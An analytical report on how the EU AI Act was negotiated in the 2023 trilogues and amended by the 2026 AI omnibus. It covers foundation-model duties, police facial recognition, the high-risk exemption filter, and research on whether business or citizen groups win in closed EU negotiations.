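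This plan returned to the Commission's original reasoning, which has some merit. A model that is harmless in a translation program may be dangerous in a medical one, and its developer cannot foresee every use. But a code without penalties depends on companies choosing to follow it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, said the plan amounted to ethical principles that nobody would check. It also reported that AI experts had written to the German government on 28 November to warn that leaving out foundation models could weaken the Act or cause it to fail.

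In a commentary, the think tank CEPS (2023) raised a separate objection, that the negotiators had introduced entirely new rules during trilogues, when it was too late to gather evidence or consult people properly. It would have preferred voluntary codes, followed by regulation if problems persisted. The tiers appeared in neither mandate, but the Parliament's mandate, which the full chamber had voted for, did contain binding duties for foundation models.

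The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing. In the week of the final trilogue, French and German ministers were still asking the negotiators not to rush. Even so, by the end of that trilogue's first session, which lasted 22 hours, the negotiators had agreed in principle on foundation models (Baccini, 2023, *22 hours not enough*) but still disagreed about police use of AI.

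### How much Mistral and Aleph Alpha changed

Several accounts attribute the three governments' position to two start-ups building foundation models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Taylor Wessing and Verfassungsblog both describe pressure from domestic AI companies. Bertuzzi told Hendrix that Mistral had shaped the French position, and that one of its co-founders was a former French state secretary with direct access to President Macron. That co-founder, Cédric O, had been in charge of digital policy. Bertuzzi thought large American companies had less success because their opposition to a rule tended to unite politicians in favour of it.

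This is fairly good evidence of influence on France, because its government changed its position and a company that wanted the change had unusually good access to its president. But France and Germany had their own reasons to want a European competitor to OpenAI, and might have changed position without much persuasion. Mistral did not exist when the Council adopted its mandate in December 2022, so the governments may just have noticed that they now had something to protect. Italy also signed the paper, though it had no company as prominent.

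The start-ups' influence on the final text is harder to establish. The three countries have about 47 per cent of the EU's population, more than enough to meet the population threshold for blocking a law. But EU rules also require at least four governments to block one, so the three needed another ally. They would also have had to defeat the whole Act, including parts they wanted, to stop one chapter. Ambassadors from all 27 governments approved the deal in February 2024.

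The approved Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) notes that free and open-source models need to meet only the copyright and training-summary requirements, unless they pose a systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

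To decide which models fall into the upper tier, the Act starts with the amount of computation used in training. Above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes a systemic risk. A common approximation for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. Tripling its size takes it to 1.8 × 10²⁵. The developer of a model above the line can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can place a smaller model in the upper tier because of its capabilities.

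GPT-4 and similar models already qualified for the upper tier, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Most models from smaller companies did not, so the three governments gained something. The Parliament would have required every developer of a foundation model to assess and reduce its risks, but the final Act applies this duty only to the upper tier. The Parliament had also excluded foundation models from its exemption for open-source software, whereas the final Act gives open models a partial exemption. That suited Mistral, which had released its first model openly in September 2023, although other supporters of open-source AI had also asked for it.

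Part of the joint paper survives in the Act's codes of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply. But the duties the codes cover are binding, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The companies therefore got lighter rules than the Parliament had voted for, but much heavier ones than the three governments had proposed. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) welcomed the agreement as a sign that the EU could still regulate technology, but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open source.

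### Police and national security

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people in a public place with a list of wanted people while a camera is filming them. The Commission proposed to ban the police from using it except to search for victims of crime or people suspected of serious offences, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. The Council widened these exceptions, while the Parliament removed them all. The Parliament also wanted to ban matching recorded faces later, except when a judge authorised it to prosecute a serious crime (Pingen 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*).

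The final Act permits live facial recognition for the same three general purposes as the Commission's draft, on tighter conditions. The differences are clearest in the rules on suspects:

- The Commission's draft covered 32 categories of offence from the European arrest warrant, if they carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.
- The Council added any other offence with a maximum sentence of at least five years.
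- The final Act lists 16 kinds of offence, such as terrorism, murder and human trafficking, and requires a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. The police need approval from a judge or an independent authority, and in an emergency they must request it within 24 hours. They must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system. The final Act requires authorisation for later matching but does not generally ban it.

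The Council secured the exceptions, though the Parliament narrowed them in some respects. The Parliament lost more clearly on emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from a face or voice. It had voted to ban this in workplaces, schools, policing and migration control, but only the bans for workplaces and schools survived. *What’s not in the EU AI Act deal*, by the digital rights group Access Now, attributes the loss of the other two to pressure from the member states. The group said the result gave migrants and already marginalised people less protection than everyone else.

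Bertuzzi likewise told Hendrix that the governments resisted limits on the police throughout the talks. They obtained a non-public section of the EU database for systems that police and migration authorities use, and an exception to the rule that two people must verify certain identifications. The Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on their personal traits, but police can still use software that forecasts crime by area.

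The Council got the national security exemption it had asked for. Pingen notes that the Council's mandate excluded national security, defence and military uses from the Act. The Commission and the Parliament had exempted only military systems. The exemption could matter even though the EU treaties already make national security the responsibility of each member state. Bertuzzi explained that governments relying on the treaties may have to defend their reasoning before the EU's highest court, whereas national courts can apply an exemption written into the Act itself. The exemption also covers private contractors.

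Even the stricter rules on facial recognition depend on enforcement. In March 2025 Hungary changed its law to allow live facial recognition for minor offences and against protesters, such as people attending Budapest Pride. EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* argues that the change fails to meet the Act's conditions and criticises EU lawmakers for not intervening. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups that campaigned for a complete ban.

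### The exemption filter and the impact assessment

The Commission's draft treated every AI system used for a listed purpose, such as hiring or asylum decisions, as high-risk, so a program that only sorts job applications by date could have fallen under the same rules as one that rejects applicants. Both the Council and the Parliament wanted a filter to exempt systems like the sorting program, and the trilogue negotiators had to decide what kind.

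The Council proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and asked the Commission to explain within a year what that meant, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). The Parliament wanted to exempt systems that posed no significant risk. Under its proposal, a company claiming the exemption had to notify an authority, which then had three months to object.

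In the final Act a system can escape the high-risk rules if it

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing human judgement; or
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people always remains high-risk. Otherwise, the provider decides whether its own product qualifies for the exemption, and needs only to document the decision and register the system. The final text dropped the Parliament's requirement for advance notice. Verfassungsblog (2024) published a legal analysis that favoured having companies apply for a waiver instead of exempting themselves. At the end of 2025, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights warned that the Act could have loopholes in practice without further guidance on which systems are high-risk (FRA, 2025).

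The impact assessment exists because the Parliament insisted on it. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's mandate contained one. The Parliament wanted to make employers, banks and public authorities think about the people affected before switching a system on, since harm depends on how an organisation uses AI as well as on how a company built it. It also wanted these organisations to involve representatives of those people, and not to use the system if they could not find a way to reduce the risks.

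Spain's request for flexibility in July 2023 eventually led to a much smaller version of the assessment. It is mandatory for public bodies, private providers of public services, and businesses that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private companies using high-risk AI, including nearly all private employers, are exempt. Those covered must describe the risks and how they plan to deal with them, and notify an authority, but they don't have to consult anyone or abandon a risky system. Verfassungsblog concluded that the trilogue had substantially narrowed the assessment's scope and substance. The assessment was still a new duty, and it remained in force after the 2026 amendments.

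### Whether the Parliament or the governments prevailed

Palmiotto (2025), in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, followed the Act through each stage to find out what raised or lowered its protection of fundamental rights. The study used process tracing, which reconstructs the sequence of events in a single case and looks for evidence that one step led to another. According to Hertie School's *Fundamental rights protection in the AI Act*, which announced an earlier talk about the project, Palmiotto compared how the Commission, the Council and the Parliament understood the problem before and during the trilogues, then looked for the reasons they differed. Over time, the Act's emphasis shifted from AI as a product to the protection of data and rights.

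The trilogues were a turning point for rights protection, according to Palmiotto's 2024 draft. Overall, the Parliament succeeded in adding safeguards, but the Council had the most decisive influence on law enforcement, migration and national security. Palmiotto attributes the Council's influence in these areas to governments' reluctance to give the EU authority over matters they regard as central to the state.

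Such a study can identify who proposed a safeguard and who resisted it, but it covers one law, so it cannot show that trilogues usually work this way. The explanation is also hard to separate from a simpler one based on bargaining power. If the talks had failed, the police would have kept operating under national law, which most governments were content with, so governments could refuse concessions without losing much. They were also largely united, whereas on foundation models three governments had broken with a position the whole Council had adopted. The veto model from the previous section predicts a stronger Council on policing for both reasons, even if governments have no special attachment to their authority over the police.

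Judgments of the trilogue depend heavily on which earlier text people compare the final Act with. Rights groups generally describe the trilogue as a defeat. Access Now's *Big wins, but gaps remain* had praised the Parliament's committees for including many of the protections campaigners wanted, and the group was disappointed with the deal because it compared it with that version. Green European Journal said the negotiators had diluted or removed human rights safeguards and that the rules for the largest foundation models were also relatively weak. People who see a victory for the Parliament on models usually compare the Act with the Commission's draft, which had no rules for them, or with the three governments' paper.

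| Dispute | Final Act compared with the Commission's text | With the Council's | With the Parliament's |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Stricter | Stricter | Laxer for most models, about as strict for the largest |
| Live facial recognition by police | Stricter | Stricter | Laxer |
| Exemption filter | Laxer | Hard to say | Laxer |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Stricter | Stricter | Laxer |
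| National security | Laxer | About the same | Laxer |

No single column is the correct baseline, because neither mandate could have become law without the other side's consent. Still, the Parliament is the only one of the three institutions that voters elect directly, and on every dispute the final Act is less cautious than the Parliament's version for at least some systems. The claim that the governments prevailed on policing is sound for national security and emotion recognition, but too strong for live facial recognition, where the final exceptions are narrower than those the Council requested.

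The Parliament prevailed on the main question about models, which was whether developers' duties would be binding. It was much less successful with regard to the many developers whose models are trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The trilogue left both companies and police forces with fewer obligations than the Parliament had voted for, but the evidence of how they achieved this differs. The 27 governments in the negotiations already wanted much of what police forces wanted, whereas start-ups had to persuade governments first. The three governments that took up the start-ups' cause still failed to keep binding rules on models out of the Act.

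## The 2026 trilogue that delayed and amended the AI Act

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply less than nine months later. The bill, usually called the AI omnibus, also loosened several smaller duties. In the negotiations, the Parliament and national governments reversed their roles from 2023. The Parliament asked for the biggest cut to the Act, an exemption for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, while most governments defended the Act.

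### Why the Commission reopened the Act

In EU usage, an omnibus is a bill that amends several existing laws at once. The Commission proposed ten omnibus packages between February 2025 and June 2026, on subjects from farming to defence, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). National leaders had called for action in October 2024, after former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi reported on Europe's economic weaknesses. Caroli (2026) writes in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the AI proposal also responded to demands from industry.

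The standards bodies had also not finished writing the European technical standards that companies can follow to show that they meet the high-risk requirements. These standards turn a general duty, such as making a system accurate enough, into something an engineer can test. National governments were late in setting up the authorities and certification arrangements that the Act relies on. Both delays appear as reasons in the preamble to the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

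The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin only after it had confirmed that the standards and other support were ready. Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, would then have six months to comply, and AI inside regulated products would have twelve. If the standards were never ready, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

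### Three opening positions

The Council settled its mandate on 13 March 2026. The Parliament voted on its mandate on 26 March, and the first trilogue took place the same day.

| Issue | Commission | Council | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Floating, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates | Fixed on those two dates | Fixed on those two dates |
| AI inside regulated products | Stays under the Act | Stays under the Act | Moves to the law for each product |
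| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Allowed for all AI systems, under conditions | Accepted the extension | Accepted the extension |
| New bans | None | Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material |
| Extra time for existing AI generators to label their output | Until 2 February 2027 | Until 2 February 2027 | Until 2 November 2026 |

The two chambers agreed on the dates from the start. Fixed dates make planning easier, but they may delay the duties. The Commission had used the same dates as the latest possible start, and its version would have brought the duties in sooner if the standards had been ready early.

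Privacy and equal treatment can conflict over the use of sensitive data. Checking whether a hiring system disadvantages an ethnic group may require knowing applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally forbids organisations to process. The 2024 Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The Commission wanted to extend it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. Civil society groups objected that this would encourage more collection of sensitive data. The final law extends the exception, but only where the processing is strictly necessary, and keeps the same safeguards.

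The 2024 Act's AI literacy rule required companies to make sure their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission proposed that governments should merely encourage this. The final law still places a duty on companies, but they only have to take measures to support their staff's learning, not guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

The dispute over products was harder to settle. The Act lists EU product safety laws in an annex with two parts. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices. A product covered by one of its laws that has a high-risk AI component must comply with both that law and the AI Act. For products under Section B laws, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the EU has to write similar requirements into the product law later. The Parliament wanted to move all of Section A into Section B, arguing that these products were already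 heavily regulated and that a second set of rules would duplicate work and add costs. Caroli objects that this would have left the sectors in legal uncertainty until the Commission updated each law, with no deadline for doing so.

### The failed session of 28 April

Cyprus, which held the Council's presidency, had agreed most of the bill with the Parliament at staff level by 17 April. A restricted note of that date, the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), lists five remaining disputes, including the wording of the new ban, the labelling deadline and the product exemption.

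The presidency reported "no support" among the governments for exempting all the product sectors, but it still proposed a package of concessions. The package would narrow the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI in a product counts as high-risk, and let the Commission limit AI Act duties that repeated a product law. The presidency also asked the governments which further steps they could accept if the Parliament wanted more. The last option it listed was to move some product laws, such as the Machinery Regulation, to Section B.

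The negotiators met in Strasbourg on 28 April and stopped after 12 hours without a deal, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026). They had already agreed in principle on a ban and on the delay, so the products were the main obstacle.

Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had personally lobbied other governments and the Commission for the industrial exemption, Caroli reports, and the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that includes his party, pressed for it in the Parliament. She also reports allegations that the EPP was following the German government's lead.

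Merz's coalition was divided. The day before the session, the parliamentary group of his coalition partner, the Social Democrats, wrote to its colleagues in the European Parliament under the heading "VERY URGENT!" and asked them to oppose any weakening of the Act's common rules. According to a summary of Euractiv's reporting in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, the group warned of inconsistent rules and gaps in protection, and expected the change to benefit foreign companies more than European ones.

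In the following week, supporters of the exemption won over France and Italy, and the Council's position softened. Caroli says the Commission, which had firmly opposed the exemption, had begun to soften too.

### The deal of 7 May

The negotiators reached agreement at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May, after a session that began the previous evening. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year late.

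Of the twelve product sectors, only machinery moved to Section B. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the final law cites possible overlaps between the AI Act and the machinery rules as the reason. The Commission must add suitable AI requirements to the machinery rules before August 2028, when the other sectors have to comply. If it meets that deadline, the exemption should not leave machines without AI rules.

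Merz's campaign is fairly strong evidence of industry influence, since a head of government took up companies' requests and other governments then changed their positions. But the presidency had suggested moving machinery three weeks before the deal, and "some delegations" had already proposed parts of the presidency's package. The campaign may therefore have persuaded governments to use a concession they had been holding in reserve.

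Manufacturers also gained more than a count of sectors suggests, because the narrower definition of a safety component applies to the sectors that stayed in Section A. AI now counts as serving a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A feature that only assists users or makes a machine run more efficiently does not qualify. The new definition should keep harmless features out of the high-risk rules, but it gives considerable weight to how the provider describes its own product.

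The new ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images or recordings of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Neither the 2024 Act nor the Commission's proposal contained one. Both chambers wanted it after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexual deepfakes on a huge scale in the winter of 2025–26. The ban has two parts:

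- A company may not sell or release a system intended for this purpose. It also may not release a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.
- Anyone using a system under the Act's rules for deployers may not use it with the aim of making such material, even if the system itself is lawful.

The ban on intimate material took effect in December 2026, a year before the postponed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. It excludes cartoonish pictures, and users are not liable for accidental results. Blocking certain requests or filtering the output can count as a safeguard.

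The negotiators also had to decide whether to give companies three or six extra months to add machine-readable labels to the output of AI generators already on sale. They settled on four months, ending on 2 December 2026.

### What the negotiators changed

| Change | Effect compared with the 2024 Act | What happened in the negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties start later | Less cautious until they start | Passed through, since both mandates had the same dates |
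| More organisations may use sensitive data to detect bias | Mixed: weaker privacy, better checks for discrimination | Passed through, with a test of strict necessity |
| Weaker AI literacy duty | Less cautious | Tightened compared with the Commission's proposal |
| Machinery leaves the Act's direct rules | Less cautious, at least until new machinery rules apply | Softened compared with the Council's mandate, tightened compared with the Parliament's |
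| Narrower definition of a safety component | Less cautious | Introduced in the presidency's compromise package |
| Commission may limit duties that duplicate product laws | Neutral if protection really is equivalent | Introduced in the presidency's compromise package |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | More cautious | Introduced by both chambers, which then settled the wording in the trilogue |
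| Four more months for labelling by existing generators | Less cautious for four months | Tightened compared with the Council's mandate, softened compared with the Parliament's |

For products, the closed trilogue left more of the Act in place than the directly elected Parliament had voted to keep, the reverse of what happened in 2023. The procedure was the same both times, but after the 2024 elections the Parliament's left wing was clearly in the minority.

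### Bargaining against the August deadline

If the talks had failed, the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied from 2 August 2026 without finished standards. Almost everyone with power over the bill wanted something laxer than that. Companies needed the delay, and so did governments, because many of their authorities were not ready. Governments' ambassadors had already called for a quick agreement in February.

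This gave each side a reason to wait for the other to give in. The EPP could expect governments to concede rather than let the whole bill fail over machinery and medical devices, while the governments could expect the EPP to back down because failure would have hurt the companies it was trying to help.

The rules for AI in products were not due to start until August 2027, so legislators could have dealt with the exemption in a later bill. Because the delay was urgent, including the exemption in the omnibus gave its supporters some of the leverage of a must-pass bill. But it also put the delay at risk, since negotiators nearly missed the deadline over the exemption.

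According to Caroli, the left concentrated on winning the new ban and let the right pursue its demands for industry, expecting the governments and the Commission to block the product exemption on its behalf. This strategy nearly failed when Germany gained allies. The left may also have made concessions for a ban it would have won anyway, because the Council had put one in its mandate two weeks before the Parliament voted.

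The deal still needed formal votes, so the deadline was tighter than it looked. Member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, and the Parliament's two responsible committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). About 65 per cent of those taking part voted in favour, compared with 85 per cent for the original Act in 2024.

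The Council adopted the law on 29 June, at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). Its staff had recommended putting the law on the list of items that ministers approve without debate. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, "at the very last minute" in the words of Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It entered into force on 27 July, 81 days after the deal and six days before the deadline. At the same pace, a deal reached a week later would have missed the deadline, though the institutions might have moved faster.

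### Relief or deregulation

Supporters describe the result as relief from deadlines that nobody could sensibly meet. Without standards, a company has to guess what an inspector will accept, and may have to redo the work when the standards appear. This is harder for small companies than for large ones. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as supporting companies while keeping the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. Caroli broadly agrees that the core requirements survive, and calls the process a qualified success.

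Critics object that the EU weakened important rules before anyone had seen them work. In April, more than 40 organisations wrote to the Parliament to warn of weaker protection for fundamental rights, especially where AI is used in biometric identification, schools and medicine. The delay also has a lasting effect because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring system launched in early 2027 could therefore escape duties it would have faced under the original timetable.

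One of the strongest criticisms of the product exemption came from Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who led the Parliament's negotiations alongside Arba Kokalari of the EPP. The mandate he was defending called for moving AI rules into separate product laws. McNamara accepted that overlapping rules can be hard to manage, but warned in an interview that this move could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

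The lack of standards is a good reason to delay the rules, but not to change them permanently. The weaker literacy duty, the narrower definition of a safety component and the separate rules for machinery will remain after the standards are ready. The case for those changes has to rest on cost and duplication, and it is strongest where another law already provides equivalent protection. The new ban does not make up for them because it protects people from a different kind of harm.

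Many companies had hoped for more from the new law. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that by July, industry was complaining that the EU's wider effort to cut regulation was too slow, while digital rights groups said it went too far. Companies were comparing the new law with the broad exemption they had asked for, while rights groups were comparing it with the 2024 Act.

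### The companion bill on data

On the same day as the AI omnibus, the Commission proposed a second bill, often called the data omnibus, to amend the EU's data and privacy laws, including its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and recognise AI training as a "legitimate interest", a legal ground for using personal data without asking for consent.

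The Council adopted its mandate on 21 October 2026, under Ireland's presidency. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it rejected the new definition of personal data, which the EU's data protection authorities had also opposed, but kept provisions to make AI training easier. The mandate would allow some use of sensitive data for training, with added safeguards. The privacy group noyb said in *AI* (2026) that the governments had created "massive loopholes for AI". EDRi, another critic, had welcomed an earlier Council draft in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) for dropping several of the most dangerous changes, but still called for the whole bill to be rejected.

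The Parliament has not yet settled its own mandate, so trilogues have not begun. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the bill, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy alone, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). In early December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within the EPP. The GDPR therefore remains unchanged more than a year after the proposal.

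Caroli had predicted in May that the data omnibus would move more slowly because no deadline was approaching. If the bill stalls, the GDPR continues to apply, so defenders of the GDPR lose nothing by waiting. The lack of a deadline is probably only part of the explanation, since the bill also reaches well beyond AI and affects almost every organisation that handles personal information.

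## Who is heard in closed EU negotiations

Lobbyists who want to change a clause during a trilogue first have to find out its current wording. They can watch the Parliament's committees online but not the negotiations, so they depend on what participants tell them. Some researchers expect this to favour companies. Others have found that citizen groups do better, although little of their evidence comes from digital law.

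### Contacts, leaks and allies

Suppose negotiators draft a compromise on a Tuesday evening and meet again on Thursday. A large company that obtains the draft that night can have its lawyers write an alternative by morning. It can then send the alternative to a contact in its home country's economics ministry, who asks the country's diplomats in Brussels to raise it in the Council. A charity with two employees may not see the draft until the following week, after the negotiators have moved on.

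*In the Shadow of Public Opinion* (Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning, 2019) found some support for this account in interviews with lobby groups. Even well-connected business associations struggled to follow the last stages of a trilogue because the talks moved so quickly. Public affairs consultancies, whose clients are mostly businesses, had the least trouble. A diplomat from a smaller member state said its lack of expertise in subjects such as IT made it an attractive target for lobbyists.

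Leaks can also be less useful to citizen groups than to companies. Whoever receives a document in confidence may have to keep quiet about it, which is a serious handicap for a group that relies mainly on publicity but no loss to a company that prefers to work privately.

But citizen groups often have allies in the negotiations. All the Parliament's political groups can send someone to the trilogue, including the Greens and the radical left. Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning (2019), in *Power at the expense of diffuse interests*, argue that the Parliament cultivates citizen groups because its mandate is weak. Turnout was only 43 per cent in each of the two previous European elections, so members looked elsewhere for evidence of public support. Members can also warn governments that refusing a popular demand will cause a scandal, and campaigners make that warning more believable.

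In the EU's banking rules of 2013, the Parliament won a cap on bankers' bonuses, which voters could easily understand. Two years earlier, Green members had helped to set up Finance Watch, a campaign group that could answer the banks' technical arguments. But to get the cap, the Parliament gave way where necessary on less prominent issues in related bills. An alliance that relies on public attention may do little for people whose interests depend on an obscure definition.

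### The right to see trilogue documents

Emilio De Capitani, a retired Parliament official, sued after the Parliament refused him full access to trilogue documents, and the EU's General Court annulled the refusal in 2018. The institutions had treated these documents as internal preparatory papers, which EU law partly protects from disclosure. According to Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning, the court found that this treatment amounted to a general presumption of secrecy. It held that trilogues are a regular part of lawmaking, so the rules on open legislation apply to them.

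The European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions treat the public, had reached a similar conclusion in 2016 after her own inquiry. She argued that citizens cannot exercise their right to take part in EU politics without knowing what is going on. She asked the institutions to publish a list of trilogue documents, at least after the talks, and to build a joint database.

The institutions had not changed their practice by 2019, and the negotiations on AI suggest that they were still far from transparent afterwards. A journalist made the AI Act's working table public after the political deal, and the Council restricted access to its note on the remaining disputes over the 2026 omnibus.

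De Capitani's victory mainly helps people who can wait for the documents they request. An institution normally has 15 working days to answer a request, and a trilogue can settle a whole chapter of a law in that time. The institution can also still refuse if it shows that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making.

### What participants report

For *Organized interests and trilogues in a post-regulatory era of EU policy-making* (2021), Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning interviewed 55 people inside the EU institutions and 45 outside, mostly from business associations, trade unions and non-governmental organisations, between 2017 and 2019. To their surprise, information about trilogues was fairly easy to get. The negotiators' four-column tables circulated freely among people with good contacts. Having an office in Brussels mattered most, whether the organisation represented companies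 or citizens.

The Council gave information more readily to business than to NGOs. Interviewees described strong access to the Council 28 times for business groups and 14 times for NGOs. One large industry association had sat in on joint meetings of the Council and the Parliament three times in eleven years. Yet interviewees credited NGOs with strong influence on the Council eight times, and business groups three times. For the Parliament, the figures were 13 for NGOs and three for business groups.

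The Parliament's negotiators often sent NGOs to lobby governments on its behalf. This happened in 20 of the 55 cases in which one EU institution used an outside group to put pressure on another. An NGO employee recalled, "I was almost negotiating for the negotiator in one case". Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning suspect that NGOs are more useful as political allies because they are more united than businesses.

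These figures are counts of remarks made in interviews, and people can misjudge their own influence or that of their rivals. An NGO has reason to tell its supporters that it changed a law, while a company may prefer that its influence go unnoticed. The researchers also left out national associations and individual companies, including multinationals, so their results cover trade associations that Google or Microsoft might belong to, but not those companies' own lobbyists.

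### A study of 1,043 lobbying positions

Dür and colleagues made one of the most thorough comparisons of business and citizen groups. They interviewed 95 Commission officials, for 70 minutes on average, about 70 proposals the Commission had made between 2008 and 2010. The officials identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 positions taken by outside groups, 651 of them by business.

For each issue, the officials placed the groups, the EU institutions, the final law and the fallback on a scale from 0 to 100. One issue was how much noise car tyres could make. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted to keep the existing limits (0), and environmental groups wanted the strictest limits (100). The officials placed the final law at 75 and the fallback at 0, so by the success formula given earlier, the environmental groups gained 75 points and the manufacturers lost 75.

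Across all the issues, 65 per cent of citizen groups gained and 12 per cent lost. Among business groups, 39 per cent gained and 44 per cent lost. The average scores depended on how much conflict there was and what power the Parliament had:

| Issues | Average score for business | Average score for citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| High conflict between groups | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Low conflict between groups | 9.6 | 15.8 |
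| Parliament legislates jointly with the Council | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Parliament has a limited role, usually just giving an opinion | 23.6 | 14.1 |

Business still scored about 20 points lower than citizen groups after the researchers allowed for differences in technical knowledge, media attention, distance from the Commission's position and several other factors. With the same adjustments, the two did about equally well when there was little conflict or when the Parliament had a limited role.

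The proposed explanation is that business lacked allies. The Commission gains power and prestige by proposing new rules, and the Parliament and citizen groups usually wanted those rules too. Most companies were defending a status quo with little or no EU regulation, so they could at best hope to limit the damage.

As a check, the researchers compared 251 of the officials' placements with what groups had written in public consultations, and the two agreed closely. The method is more troubling for the 36 per cent of business groups that wanted exactly the fallback, because they cannot score above zero however skilfully they lobby. Leaving out every group in that position did not change the main findings.

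The result for the Parliament's role is less reliable. The averages in the table are consistent with each other only if about 3 per cent of the business scores came from issues on which the Parliament had a limited role, so this comparison may be based on very few cases. The paper's counts of issues under the two procedures also add up to 122 instead of 112.

The researchers compared procedures in which the Parliament had more or less power, not laws made in trilogues with laws made in public. Trilogues belong to the procedure in which the Parliament has more power. Citizen groups did well under that procedure, but they might have done better in open talks. The study also begins with the Commission's proposal, so it misses cases where a company persuaded the Commission not to propose a rule.

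A scale of this kind does not measure how much money is at stake. When Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall summarised their findings on a London School of Economics blog, a reader who had worked in lobbying objected that businesses ask for more than they expect to get. A concession that looks small on the scale may be worth millions to a multinational, which has no reason to publicise it.

### Why other researchers found no difference

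Two earlier studies, by the political scientists Christine Mahoney (2008) and Heike Klüver (2013), came closest to this one in scale. Dür and colleagues report that both concluded a group's type made no difference to its success.

According to Voltolini (2013), in *Book Review*, Klüver examined 56 policy issues and more than 2,500 interest groups. She used software that estimates a document's political position from how often particular words appear in it to analyse the Commission's proposals, the final laws and the groups' consultation submissions. She then checked whether the final law had moved closer to each group's position.

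Her baseline was therefore the Commission's proposal, not the fallback. In the median positions that Dür and colleagues report, the fallback is at 0, business at 27, the outcome at 50 and the Commission's proposal at 70. Citizen groups are further towards the strict end than the Commission. Treating these medians as one imaginary issue gives:

| Baseline | Score for business | Score for citizen groups |
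|---|---|---|
| Fallback, at 0 | +4 | +50 |
| Commission's proposal, at 70 | +20 | −20 |

Citizen groups win easily on the first baseline, and business wins on the second. Klüver found no difference between the two kinds of group, so the baseline cannot be the whole explanation.

Klüver (2013) treats lobbying as a contest between camps, each made up of everyone who wants the same result on an issue, whether or not they work together. She attributes success mainly to the information, citizen support and economic power of the whole camp. A consumer group that sides with a large industry may therefore win because of the industry's economic power. After researchers account for each camp's strength, the type of group may explain little more about who succeeds.

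The two studies also covered different lobbyists. Klüver studied those that answered public consultations, and Voltolini points out that this misses groups that rely on other routes. The later study covered those prominent enough for a Commission official to remember. Both could miss a company that worked only through its national government. Dür and colleagues say their method improves on Mahoney's and Klüver's by using a finer scale, separating the issues within each bill and accounting for what would happen if the bill failed.

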